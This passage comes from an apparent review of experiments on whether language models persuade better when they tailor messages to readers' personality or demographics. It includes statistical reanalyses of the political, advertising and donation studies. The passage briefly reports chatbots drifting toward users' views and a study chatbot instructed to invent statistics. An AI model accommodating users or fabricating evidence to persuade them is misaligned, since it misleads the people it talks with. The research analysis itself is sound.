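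Matching may not have caused the difference for Rome. The published examples of personalised ads are all longer than the generic example, and some are much livelier. The one for people low in conscientiousness invites them to sleep in and get lost in the cobbled streets, while the generic one recommends "authentic Italian cuisine" and "breathtaking landmarks". Describing a reader to ChatGPT may produce better writing, which would appeal to people with other personalities too. The researchers could have checked this by also showing people an ad that ChatGPT had personalised for somebody else.

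Matz and colleagues count 20 significant effects out of the 33 they tested across the seven studies, far more than chance would produce. But the 33 effects are not independent, because many are based on different answers from the same people. The researchers also stopped testing agreeableness after it failed in the early studies, so the count is partly a result of choosing traits that had already worked.

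### Political ads and openness

Simchon and colleagues tested matching with political messages. They took ten real ads from a collection of 1,552 that had appeared on Facebook in the UK, and used a language model to score how much each ad's text would appeal to open people. Participants rated how persuasive the ads were on a scale from 1 to 5 and filled in a questionnaire about their own openness. If $z_i$ is a person's openness and $z_j$ is an ad's openness score, both in standard deviations from the average, the mismatch between them is

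$$\text{mismatch}_{ij}=|z_i-z_j|.$$

Someone one standard deviation above average in openness who reads an ad one standard deviation below average has a mismatch of 2. Each unit of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.07 points in the first study (440 participants) and by 0.08 points in a second (804 participants), so a mismatch of 2 would lower a rating by about 0.15 points compared with a perfect match. These estimates account for the possibility that open people rate all ads differently, or that everyone prefers certain ads.

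The researchers then asked GPT-3 and ChatGPT to rewrite ads in two versions, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it. About 800 people rated the ads from each model. The effect of mismatch was −0.01 for GPT-3, which narrowly missed significance, and −0.03 for ChatGPT, which was significant. The machine-written ads showed a weaker matching effect than real campaign ads.

Matching may have had a larger effect with real ads than with rewritten ones because the real ads differed in their politics as well as their style. Less open people tend to be more conservative, so a person might prefer an ad with a matching openness score because they agree with its politics. A rewritten ad keeps the original subject and changes mainly how it is presented. If this explanation is right, the smaller effects are closer to what a campaign could gain by rewording a message for different personalities.

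Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects add up. In their simulation, showing people a perfectly matched ad instead of one with the typical amount of mismatch persuades an extra 2,490 out of every 100,000. They note that a shift of a few thousand could decide a close election. But they count anyone who rates the ad above 3 out of 5 for persuasiveness as persuaded. Someone could give that rating without changing their opinion, and many who did may have already agreed with the ad.

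### Comparing different readers of the same ad

*LLM-Generated Ads*, the study of machine and human ads from the first section, also appeared to find an effect of matching. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write one-line ads for a fictional phone, the Xphone, and took the human-written ads from an earlier study. Each participant rated one ad. People high in openness rated the phone 4.14 out of 5 on average after seeing GPT-3.5's openness ad, compared with 3.71 for other people who saw it, and were also more likely to say they would buy the phone. The researchers attribute this to the match between the ad and the reader.

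The gap could also exist because open people like new products in general, including phones. The comparison is between two groups who read the same ad, so it can't rule this out. A test of matching would also need to compare open people who read the openness ad with open people who read the other ad, and the researchers don't report that comparison.

People high in neuroticism, however, gave the machine's neuroticism ad lower scores than other people did. Their intention to buy was 3.77, compared with 4.15 for the others, though the difference was not significant. The researchers suggest that appealing to people's anxieties may make them more cautious. The ads by human experts showed a similar pattern.

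Participants then chose their favourite from all four ads. The two openness ads got 58% of the votes, and the two neuroticism ads got 42%. An advertiser who knew nothing about the audience could have used this result to choose an openness ad.

### When the product matters more than the reader

Some ways of describing a product appeal to most people because they suit the product. Xu and colleagues studied this in three experiments in China, using messages that GPT-4 wrote for people high or low in a trait. As in Matz and colleagues' early studies, participants compared two opposite messages on an 11-point scale, rating which was more persuasive, which made them feel more positive about the topic and which made them more likely to act.

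The first experiment had 189 participants and used messages about smartwatches and flu vaccination, tailored to openness or conscientiousness. Matching had a significant effect only for conscientiousness and vaccination. The researchers noticed that GPT-4 had changed the messages' content as well as their style. The smartwatch message for less open people mentioned health data, calls and payments. The one for more open people called the watch "a timepiece of art" and said little about what it could do.

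For the second experiment, the researchers told GPT-4 which features to include in both versions, a technique they call semantic anchoring. The message for open people now described paying with a light touch in a café, and the other described payment as a convenience for everyday shopping. Among 219 new participants, matching had a significant effect for three of the four combinations of topic and trait, and the effect for the fourth was in the same direction.

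Xu and colleagues conclude that anchoring makes matching more reliable. This is plausible, but they compared two separate experiments instead of randomly assigning people to anchored or unanchored messages. Anchoring also seems to have weakened the one effect that was significant without it. People high and low in conscientiousness differed by about 0.7 standard deviations in their preference for the unanchored vaccination messages, but by no more than 0.45 for the anchored ones. Some of the original effect may have come from differences in the facts the messages contained, which anchoring removed.

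The third experiment added five topics: photography workshops, collectible toys in sealed boxes, a music festival, disaster relief and bottled water. The researchers expected four of these to suit a particular trait, such as extraversion for the festival and agreeableness for disaster relief. They ran 18 tests (three questions for each of six combinations of topic and trait). Matching had a significant effect in 16 tests, and in 13 there was a significant preference for one version regardless of the reader's personality. Agreeableness, which had never mattered in Matz and colleagues' studies, had a significant effect on at least one of the questions about disaster relief. This supports the idea that the earlier ads contained little that appealed to agreeable people.

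Matching was therefore significant slightly more often than the general preference. But for the festival, it was too weak to change which message was best, because even introverts preferred the extravert message on average. Participants' average preference was between 0.65 and 0.74 standard deviations on the extravert message's side of the midpoint. Extraverts and introverts differed by at most 0.68 standard deviations, so the introverts' average was at most about 0.34 below the overall one, which leaves it at least 0.3 on the extravert message's side. The same calculation shows that less agreeable people also preferred the agreeable appeal for disaster relief.

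So a festival that sent introverts the message written for introverts would probably do worse than one that sent everybody the extravert message, even though matching did have an effect. Tailoring is more useful for a product such as bottled water, where neither version worked better overall. The participants were mostly graduates in their twenties, and people in other countries may associate different traits with the same products.

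### Ratings, spending and beliefs

Most of this evidence comes from people's judgements of messages. Xu and colleagues' "attitude change" question asked which message made people feel more positive, but nobody gave an opinion of the topic before reading. The prices in Matz and colleagues' 2024 studies are closer to behaviour, although no one had to pay them. Only the Facebook campaigns measured purchases and installations. Jankovič and colleagues studied users who had real tasks to complete, and those users' experience led them to suggest that a message people find persuasive may not get them to act.

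Simchon and colleagues defend the use of persuasiveness ratings by citing a meta-analysis in which these ratings correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions. That correlation is substantial, but it means the two share only about 17% of their variance. Matching usually changes ratings by a fraction of a point, and a correlation of this size doesn't guarantee that beliefs will change too. In Nai and colleagues' results for conscientious people, ratings and beliefs even moved in opposite directions.

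In an older experiment, which Matz and colleagues described in their 2017 paper, participants who received advice from a computer were more likely to change their initial opinions if the style of the advice matched how dominant they were. Dominance isn't one of the Big Five, though it resembles the assertive side of extraversion. Dell'Oglio and colleagues (March 2026) adapted corrections of false claims to readers' personalities, but a language model judged the results instead of people. Simulated readers have matched real ones poorly, so the study is weak evidence of whether such corrections would change anyone's beliefs.

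The broadest evidence is a 2022 meta-analysis by Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues, which covered 702 experimental tests of messages that matched people's motivations. Simchon and colleagues give the average effect as a correlation of 0.17. If half the people in an experiment get a matched message, and responses follow a bell curve, that correlation means a random person from the matched group will respond more favourably than a random person from the other group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if matching had no effect.

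This average combines effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and motivations include much more than personality traits. For example, a message about avoiding losses would count as matched for someone who worries about losses. The average is therefore good evidence that matching a message to its reader tends to help a little, but it doesn't show how much a Big Five profile would add to belief change.

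## Does tailoring beat a good generic argument, or add to a conversation?

Most of the personality experiments compared matched messages with mismatched ones, which doesn't show whether tailored messages work better than one well-written message sent to everyone. Several larger trials have compared tailored messages and conversations with generic ones, and most of them measured opinions instead of ratings. Language models changed people's opinions in most of these trials, but information about the recipient added little or nothing. In the largest set of experiments, this information added less than half a point on a 100-point scale.

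### What the models knew about people

Nearly all of these trials gave the model demographic and political information, not Big Five scores:

- Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, used age, ethnicity, gender, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement.
- Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, used a similar list that also included income and marital status.
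- Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, used gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.
- Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used each person's prior stance and reasons for it. Some of their experiments added demographics, politics and attitudes such as trust in AI.
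- Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, used age, gender, political ideology and religiosity.
- Jiang, Guo and colleagues, in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, used demographics, opinions, a one-sentence self-portrait and two psychological measures: openness to change and need for closure (roughly, a dislike of uncertainty).
- Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025), in *Tailored Truths*, used Big Five scores from the TIPI as well as demographics.

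Only the last of these, a trial with 33 participants, gave the model a Big Five profile, so the others can't show directly whether personality tailoring works.

These trials are still relevant because they test whether a model can turn facts about a reader into a better argument, which personality tailoring requires. They also test whether the best political message differs between groups such as Democrats and Republicans. A person's party seems more relevant than extraversion to an argument about NATO, so if tailoring to party gains nothing there, a large gain from tailoring to extraversion would be surprising. This reasoning is weaker for advertising, where a reader's tastes may matter more than their politics.

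### Single political messages

In July 2023, Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write messages of about 200 words for Americans during a survey. The 8,587 participants had already given their demographic and political details. About 64% of them, chosen at random, got a message tailored to between one and nine of these details. Another 16% got a generic message, 10% got a message tailored to details that were wrong for them, and 10% got no message.

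Each message argued for a position on one of four issues. Participants then answered five questions about their support for that position. The table shows how many percentage points higher average support was in each group than in the group that received no message.

| Issue | Tailored | Generic | Tailored to wrong details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
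| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| All four | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

The last row is an average that gives more weight to the more precise estimates. The tailored messages did 1.37 points worse than the generic ones, but this difference is not significant (p = 0.226). The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3.6 to 0.8 points, so tailoring could have had a small advantage that the study missed, but not a large one. On China and NATO, the tailored messages did significantly worse. None of the messages increased support for renewable energy much, and most participants already supported it.

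The NATO results show that comparing only matched and mismatched messages can mislead. Matched messages had almost six times the effect of mismatched ones, a highly significant difference, but generic messages did better than both. An experiment without the generic group would have made tailoring look very effective.

Hackenburg and Margetts call the generic version the "best message". GPT-4 wrote a new one for each reader, with instructions to persuade "a person" instead of a person with certain attributes. Hackenburg and Margetts didn't test several generic messages and choose the most persuasive one, which would have been harder to beat.

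Giving GPT-4 more information didn't clearly help. Each additional detail was associated with a gain of 0.13 points (p = 0.20), and messages based on nine details did not do significantly better than messages based on one. No single detail was significantly more useful than the others.

One possible explanation is that the tailoring was too subtle. The researchers had told GPT-4 not to mention the reader's details, so that nobody would notice the targeting. They later asked participants what kind of person would find the message persuasive. People who had read a correctly tailored message were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of a generic one to answer "somewhat similar" to themselves.

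Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three other explanations. The best argument for a policy may not depend on who is reading it. GPT-4 may be wrong about what different groups believe. Or it may know a group's typical view but assume everyone in the group holds it, which could produce stereotyped messages that put readers off. Newer models might know more about groups and individuals, but tailoring still wouldn't help if the same argument is best for everyone.

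The researchers tested only one model and one way of instructing it. Teeny and Matz, who worked on the iPhone experiments, warned against reading too much into the result. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that the result doesn't show that personalisation is ineffective, and they expect future experiments to find some advantages.

Argyle and colleagues reached a similar result in May 2024 with two experiments, one on immigration (1,862 Americans) and one on how schools should handle controversial social and political topics (1,819 Americans). Participants answered three policy questions, then read a message or had a six-turn conversation, and then answered the questions again. GPT-4 argued against each person's prior stance, or for a position on one side if the person was neutral. The researchers compared four approaches:

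- a generic message
- a message tailored to the person's demographics and politics
- a conversation in which the model argued directly for its position
- a "motivational interview", in which the model asked questions to help people talk themselves into the position

They expected each approach to work better than the one before it, from the generic message up to the motivational interview. Instead, the first three had similar effects. The interview was often the weakest, and on immigration it had no significant effect. Most effects were between 2.5 and 4 percentage points, compared with people who read or chatted about board games.

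Each approach had a little over 300 participants per experiment. According to Argyle and colleagues, this was enough to detect differences of more than about 1.5 points, so a smaller benefit from tailoring could have gone unnoticed.

They also looked at what GPT-4 changed when it tailored a message. A newer model summarised each text's main argument in one sentence, and a program mapped the summaries by similarity of meaning. The summaries of tailored and generic messages overlapped strongly, while the full texts formed separate clusters, so GPT-4 had apparently changed the presentation much more than the argument. This made the experiment cleaner, but it also means the results provide little evidence about what would happen if a model chose a different argument for each person.

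The model had participants' personal details in both kinds of conversation, so the experiments can't show whether those details add anything to a conversation. That requires a comparison with conversations in which the model doesn't have them.

### Debates with and without personal data

Salvi and colleagues made this comparison with 900 Americans. Each participant debated either GPT-4 or another participant, and in some debates the opponent could see the participant's demographic details and political affiliation. The topics fell into three groups by how strongly people tend to feel about them. These combinations gave 12 conditions, each with 50 debates.

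Participants rated their agreement with a proposition, such as that students should wear school uniforms, from 1 to 5. The researchers then randomly assigned them a side to argue. After about ten minutes of written debate, participants rated their agreement again. The researchers reversed some of the ratings so that a higher number always meant a view closer to the opponent's side.

GPT-4 with personal data increased the odds of a higher final rating by 81.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 26.0% to 160.7%. But the comparison is with human opponents who had no personal data. It combines two changes: replacing a human with GPT-4, and giving GPT-4 the data. Without the data, GPT-4 increased the odds by 21.9% compared with humans (−16.2% to 77.3%), which is not significant. Dividing one odds ratio by the other gives the estimated contribution of the data:

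$$\frac{1.812}{1.219}\approx1.487.$$

So personal data raises the odds by about 49%, not 81%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so these percentages sound larger than the changes in probability they describe. If 40% of people who debate a human end up above some point on the scale, the figures imply about 45% for GPT-4 without personal data and 55% with it.

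Even the 49% gain is uncertain. Salvi and colleagues originally reported it as significant (p = 0.04), but they later found a calculation error. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) give a p-value of 0.07 and an interval of −2.9% to 127.6%, and write that the comparison can't establish that personalisation gives GPT-4 an advantage. The comparison has 150 people on each side. If the true gain were 49%, it would need about 350 on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

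Other researchers have misread the 81% figure. Timm and colleagues write that models were about 80% more persuasive when they had their opponent's demographics, which attributes the whole difference between GPT-4 and humans to the demographic data. Caffier and colleagues cite the 2024 version of the study as evidence that personalised content is more persuasive than generic content. That version reported a significant difference between GPT-4 with and without the data, but the corrected published article no longer supports that finding.

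Human debaters didn't benefit from having the data. Their opponents' odds of a higher rating were 15.7% lower than in ordinary human debates, although this difference could easily be due to chance. Debaters given the data had only a few minutes to read it and write an argument, so the debates may not show what a prepared campaigner could do with it.

Opinions moved only slightly. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version with 820 participants, reports that people who debated a human moved an average of 0.22 points away from their opponent, while people who debated GPT-4 with access to their personal data moved 0.14 points towards it. People in the other two conditions also moved away from their opponent on average. Participants presented their own case before reading their opponent's, so some may have persuaded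 themselves of the side they had to argue. Much of GPT-4's advantage over humans therefore comes from people moving away from their human opponents.

It's also unclear what GPT-4 did with the data. The debates were very similar in features such as analytical language, emotional tone and pronouns whether or not GPT-4 had the data. But these measures count words and don't capture the content of an argument, so the data could still have affected which arguments GPT-4 chose.

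### The largest test of personalised conversations

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues have by far the most data. Their experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025 with 76,977 British adults, most of whom talked with one of 19 language models about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

The researchers tested three kinds of personalisation:

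- They added the participant's prior stance and written reasons for it to the model's instructions.
- They trained models on earlier persuasive conversations, about half of which came with the participant's stance, reasons, demographics, politics and related attitudes.
- They used a second model, called a reward model, to choose between at least 12 possible replies at each turn. It picked the reply that it predicted would be most persuasive, and in the personalised version it could see the same information about the participant.

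To combine the results, they calculated the effect separately for different experiments and types of model, then took a weighted average. If $\hat\theta_i$ is one of the estimates and $s_i$ is its standard error, the average is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_i \hat\theta_i/s_i^2}{\sum_i 1/s_i^2}.$$

An estimate with half the standard error of another therefore gets four times the weight. Overall, personalisation increased the persuasive effect by 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64), and no method increased it by more than 1 point in any experiment. The average effect across all conditions was 9.4 points, so personalisation added about 5% to it.

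Other changes made more difference in the same experiments. The table gives each gain in points on the 0–100 scale.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Using personal information | 0.43 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (commercial models) | 0.63 |
| Training a model with ten times the computing power | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open-source models) | 2.32 |
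| Having a conversation with GPT-4o instead of reading its message | 2.94 |
| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |

A persuader with limited resources would therefore get more from a one-line instruction to use evidence than from collecting personal data.

The information adds 0.43 points to the effect of an ordinary conversation, in which the model can already learn a lot from what the person writes over an average of seven turns. A profile could help more when the persuader gets only one message, but Hackenburg and Margetts found no gain in that case.

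Hackenburg and colleagues didn't use trait scores, but a person's own reasons for a belief seem more useful to a persuader than the person's extraversion. If reasons, prior stance and demographics together add less than half a point, five trait scores are unlikely to add much more, although they might help a model choose a tone the person likes.

The pooled gain of 0.43 points is compatible with the smaller political trials. It falls within Hackenburg and Margetts' interval for single messages, which runs up to about 0.8 points. Argyle and colleagues could detect differences of about 1.5 points with a little over 300 people per group. To detect a difference of 0.43 points with the same measure, they would have needed about 12 times as many people.

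The debates are harder to compare because Salvi and colleagues reported odds. A standard approximation converts an odds ratio into standard deviations:

$$d\approx\frac{\sqrt3}{\pi}\ln(\text{odds ratio}).$$

In the debates, the gain from personal data was about 0.22 standard deviations, with an interval of −0.02 to 0.45. If opinion shifts in the *Levers* experiments varied about as much as in the PUPPET conversations (a standard deviation of 22 points), the 0.43-point gain in *Levers* would be about 0.02 standard deviations, roughly a tenth of the debate estimate. The interval for the debates includes this smaller estimate, which is the better guide because it comes from a much larger sample.

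The findings differ more clearly on whether conversation itself helps. In the *Levers* experiments, GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive, while Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage. Sample size may explain some of this difference too. A 41% increase on a 3-point effect is only 1.2 points, which Argyle and colleagues' experiments could easily have missed.

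### Chatbots with psychological information

Timm and colleagues had 33 participants each read one argument by a human and one by GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, and debate the model four times, with a different topic each time. In one debate the model had no special strategy. In another it had the participant's Big Five scores and demographics, and in a third it could invent statistics. The "mixed" debate combined the last two. One copy of the model suggested how to appeal to the participant, another made up suitable statistics, and a third wrote the reply.

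The mixed debates had a 51% chance of moving people towards the model's side, compared with 32% for the arguments by humans. With 33 participants, that gap amounts to about six people. The gap can't be attributed to tailoring to personality because, unlike the human arguments, the mixed debates were also interactive, were written by a machine, and contained false statistics.

Comparing the personalised debates with those that had no special strategy is a better test of the profile, because the model knew the participant's prior stance in both. Caffier and colleagues list Timm and colleagues' study among those that found no benefit from personalisation. But the study, the one trial that used Big Five scores, had so few participants that it could have detected only a very large benefit, so it doesn't settle whether personalisation helps.

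Jiang and colleagues recruited 266 Americans and had some of them debate a GPT-4o chatbot that was given an unusually full profile of each participant. The profile included the two psychological measures, the self-portrait, and the participant's prior stance, confidence and written argument. The chatbot argued against the participant's view for at least ten minutes. Other participants debated a chatbot without the profile, and a control group read an opposing statement and could search the web.

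Jiang and colleagues measured how far people's answers moved on a five-point scale. Compared with the control group, people who used the personalised chatbot moved 0.179 points further (p = 0.34), and people who used the standard one moved 0.122 points further (p = 0.48). Based on the published means and standard deviations, the difference between the two chatbots is about 0.06 points, with an interval of roughly −0.32 to 0.43. The difference is tiny compared with this uncertainty, so the results for the human participants don't support the researchers' conclusion that personalisation amplified the change.

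These figures also count change in either direction, as Lukin and colleagues' averages probably did, so a personalised chatbot that annoyed some people and convinced others would look more influential than one that did neither.

The chatbots changed their own positions much more than the participants did. The researchers asked each chatbot for its opinion after the debate, and its answer had usually moved towards the participant's side. The average movement was 1.19 points for the standard chatbot and 1.48 for the personalised one. This difference may also be due to chance, but it suggests how personal data could make a chatbot less persuasive. Developers train these models to be agreeable to users, and a model with more information about a user's views may accommodate them more easily.

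### Donations, and the cost of a wrong profile

Caffier and colleagues tested tailoring with small amounts of real money. In two experiments, Americans read six short posts in the style of X (formerly Twitter), each asking for donations to a different cancer charity. They could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. In each set, one post was generic, one was tailored to the participant's demographic group and one to an opposite group. For an older, religious, right-leaning man, for example, the opposite-group post would be one for young, non-religious, left-leaning women.

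In the first experiment, with 658 participants, the tailored posts did not raise significantly more than the generic ones. In the second, with 642 participants, the average tailored post received 13.7% of the bonus, significantly more than a generic post (11.1%) or a wrongly tailored one (11.0%).

The posts by GPT-4.5 were the same in both experiments, so better machine tailoring can't explain the change. But the human writers in the first experiment were students and graduates trained in behavioural science, who wrote for various groups, while those in the second were members of the public who wrote for people like themselves and competed for prizes. The gain from tailoring did not differ significantly between human and machine posts, but the main result combines them, so some of the effect may come from human writers who knew their audience well.

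Participants also saw all six posts together and had a fixed amount to give. A tailored post could therefore attract money that would otherwise have gone to another charity, without making anyone more generous. In Matz and colleagues' iPhone experiments, matching had a small, non-significant effect on price when each person saw only one ad. A charity would need a similar test, with one appeal per person, to find out whether tailoring increases total donations.

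Participants' ratings of the machine-written posts show more clearly that a wrong profile makes a post less persuasive. In the second experiment, they rated generic posts 4.94 out of 7 for persuasiveness, tailored posts 4.93 and wrongly tailored posts 4.55. The first experiment had the same pattern, with tailored posts beating wrongly tailored ones only because the wrongly tailored ones did badly. Wrong tailoring had no such effect on ratings of the human-written posts, perhaps because the human writers tailored less strongly.

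In the first donation experiment, wrongly tailored posts received a share of the donated money 3.8 percentage points smaller than correctly tailored posts did. In the second, wrongly tailored posts raised about as much as generic ones. In Hackenburg and Margetts' political experiment, wrongly tailored messages had about half the effect of generic ones, a significant difference.

This matters for personality tailoring because inferred trait scores are so often wrong. Suppose a correctly tailored message gains $g$ compared with a generic one, a wrongly tailored message loses $l$, and the profile is right with probability $q$. The average gain from tailoring is

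$$qg-(1-q)l.$$

With a typical profile inferred from social media, about 60% of people get the message meant for their half of the scale. Tailoring then helps only if $g$ is more than two-thirds of $l$. The donations in the second experiment easily meet this condition, since the gain was 2.6 percentage points of the bonus and the loss was 0.1. Tailoring wouldn't improve the ratings of GPT-4.5's posts at any level of accuracy, because even the correctly tailored posts gained nothing.

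Most errors in a trait profile would probably cause a smaller loss. Caffier and colleagues gave people posts that were wrong about several of their characteristics at once, whereas many errors in inferred extraversion involve people near the middle of the scale, who may not mind either version.

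## Why do the measured gains differ so much?

Women who saw a Facebook ad that matched their extraversion were 54% more likely to buy something than women who saw a mismatched one, yet personal information made political conversations only about 5% more effective. Part of the gap comes from what each experiment compared, because different comparisons of the same two messages can make tailoring look valuable or nearly worthless.

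### What tailoring can gain

Suppose a persuader has several messages and knows everyone's trait profile. Let $\tau_m(x)$ be the average belief change that message $m$ causes in people with profile $x$. The most that tailoring can gain is

$$G=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_m \tau_m(x)\right]-\max_m \mathbb{E}\left[\tau_m(x)\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the whole audience, and $\max_m$ means the value for the best message. The term to the left of the minus sign is the average effect when the persuader sends each profile the message that works best for it. The term to the right is the average effect when the persuader sends everyone the one message with the highest average effect.

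If one message is best for every profile, both calculations use that message every time, so $G$ is zero, even if some people respond to it ten times as strongly as others. Shchetkina and Berman (2024), in *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?*, call differences between people "actionable" only when personalising improves meaningfully on the best single message. That requires a crossover, where different messages are best for different people.

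The invented example below has two messages and two groups of equal size. The numbers are points of belief change.

| | High in the trait | Low in the trait | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 6 | 4 | 5.0 |
| Message B | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |

The best generic choice is A, which gains 5.0 points. Perfect tailoring gives A to high scorers and B to low scorers, for an average of 5.5. Giving everyone the wrong message gains 4.0. An experimenter could therefore report any of these advantages for tailoring:

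| Tailored messages compared with | Advantage |
|---|---|
| Mismatched messages | 1.5 |
| A or B at random | 0.75 |
| The best generic message | 0.5 |

In the model from the first section, this example has $c=0.25$ (A's general advantage) and $d=0.75$ (the trait-by-message interaction). Matched messages beat mismatched ones by $2d$, a difference that does not depend on $c$. They beat the best generic message by only $d-c$, or by nothing if $c$ is larger than $d$, as with the crossword ads.

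Comparing tailored messages with random ones also makes tailoring look more effective than it is. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, used a model to target five anti-Biden ads, while the control group got one of the five at random. In the invented example, a third of the advantage over random messages comes from dropping the weaker message, which a campaign could do without knowing anything about its audience.

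### When the profile is wrong

If the persuader guesses the trait correctly 70% of the time, tailoring yields $0.7\times5.5+0.3\times4.0=5.05$ points. The gain over sending everyone A falls by 90%, from 0.5 to 0.05 points.

In this example, tailoring beats sending everyone A only when the profile's accuracy is above two-thirds. At 60%, the accuracy of a typical inference from social media, tailoring yields only 4.9 points. A persuader who knew all these numbers would ignore the profile and send everyone A, but most persuaders don't know how each message affects each group.

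Errors shrink the difference between matched and mismatched messages much less. At 70% accuracy, people who get the message meant for their inferred trait level move 5.05 points, and people who get the other one move 4.45. This difference of 0.6 points is still 40% of the 1.5-point difference with perfect accuracy. An experiment with inferred traits could therefore find a clear benefit from matching even when tailoring is worth almost nothing to the persuader.

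### How much do people's responses differ?

According to Shchetkina and Berman, the possible gain from tailoring depends on how much people differ in their response to the same message, how much the messages differ in their average effect, and how closely each person's responses to different messages are correlated.

The correlation matters because someone who responds strongly to one message may respond strongly to all of them. Suppose responses follow a bell curve, and two messages have the same average effect and the same standard deviation between people, $\sigma$. If the responses to the two messages correlate at $\rho$, perfect tailoring gains

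$$G=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\pi}}.$$

With $\sigma=2$ points, the gain is 0.80 points if the correlation is 0.5, but only 0.36 if it is 0.9. If one message is also a point better on average, the gain at a correlation of 0.9 drops to about 0.06.

This could explain some of the disappointing results with language models. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, when GPT-4 tailored its messages, it changed their presentation much more than their main argument. Two wordings of the same argument probably persuade much the same people.

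Shchetkina and Berman applied their model to two large field experiments that encouraged people to get a flu vaccination. In the Penn-Geisinger experiment, which tested 19 approaches, they estimate that choosing an approach for each person would do 18% better than using the best one for everybody. In the Walmart experiment, which tested 22, the estimated gain was only 4%. They attribute the difference mainly to greater variation in how people responded to the same approach in the Penn-Geisinger experiment, largely because its researchers had more relevant information about people. In both experiments, though, a slightly lower correlation between responses to different approaches would have raised the gain more than an equal improvement in either of the other factors.

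The best evidence on how much responses to political ads vary comes from Coppock, Hill and Vavreck's *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020). During the 2016 US presidential campaign, they randomly assigned 34,000 Americans to watch campaign ads or a car insurance ad. Across 59 experiments with 49 campaign ads, an ad moved opinions of a candidate by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The average effect on voting intentions was 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The estimated standard deviation of the effects across experiments was 0.07 points for opinions and 2 percentage points for voting intentions.

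All these numbers are small, but the standard deviations are larger than the averages. An ad one standard deviation better than average would shift voting intentions by 2.7 points, almost four times as much as a typical ad. That is a reason to test ads and pick a good one. Tailoring can help only if people differ in which ad works best on them, and the researchers found little sign of this. Average effects were similar for Democrats, Republicans and independents, and for people inside and outside the most contested states.

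The researchers found that Democrats responded more to pro-Democratic ads than to pro-Republican ones, with no such pattern among Republicans. But a campaign can't use this difference to choose its ads, since the two kinds of ad support opposing candidates. The researchers didn't measure personality, because they had spent their budget on many short surveys instead of a few long ones. Their results make large differences between parties unlikely but can't rule out differences between personalities.

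*Machine learning reveals how personalized climate communication can both succeed and backfire* (2021) offers some evidence on the other side. Its reanalysis of a climate advertising experiment found that a program could predict who would respond most positively and most negatively, with party, ethnicity and age as the best predictors. This shows that people respond differently to a campaign, but not that another ad would suit some of them better. Still, if an ad puts some people off, a campaign can gain by not sending it to them, because sending nothing has no effect.

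### A direct test against the best single ad

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) compared targeted ads with the best ad for everyone, as in the formula. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, they first showed video ads about an immigration bill or a universal basic income to more than 23,000 people. They used the responses to train a program to choose the best ad for each kind of person. They then tested the program on more than 5,000 new people, who saw its choice, the ad that had performed best overall, a random ad, or only basic information about the policy.

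Targeting by a single attribute, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best ad. Adding more attributes, up to four, didn't increase the benefit. The benefit varied a lot between the two issues. On immigration, the law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports, targeting was more than twice as effective as the best single ad. In a second experiment, the researchers also chose which issue to raise with each person, and targeting did no better than a single well-tested ad.

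Hackenburg and Margetts found no advantage for GPT-4's tailored messages, but they tested a different method from Tappin and colleagues. Tappin and colleagues' program chose between existing ads, using thousands of responses that showed which kinds of people each ad had persuaded. GPT-4 wrote new messages to appeal to a person with certain attributes, and nobody had tested those messages beforehand. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) blurs this distinction by attributing the 70% gain to messages "crafted" for their audience. That gain is good evidence for measuring what works on each group, but much weaker evidence for asking a model to write something suitable.

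The 70% is also a relative gain. If the best single ad moves people by 2 points, targeting adds 1.4 points. Getting those extra 1.4 points requires a large experiment beforehand. David Rand, one of the researchers, points out that it is much harder for campaigns than for online retailers to learn whether their ads worked.

It's not clear why extra attributes didn't help. Party may already capture most of what matters for a political issue, or the first experiment may have been too small to show what works on narrower groups. Extra attributes did help in *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities*, a study of messages about energy-efficient light bulbs. Targeting on 20 attributes lowered the average energy score (lower is better) from 1.88 with the best uniform message to 1.84. Targeting on ten lowered it only from 1.87 to 1.86. A trait profile might therefore be worth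 adding for some products, even if it is worth little to a campaign that already knows people's parties.

### Outcomes, small samples and selective publication

Some studies find larger gains because they measure outcomes that are easier to change. *Sensed but Not Told* describes experiments that varied a charity chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality. These changes affected people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations.

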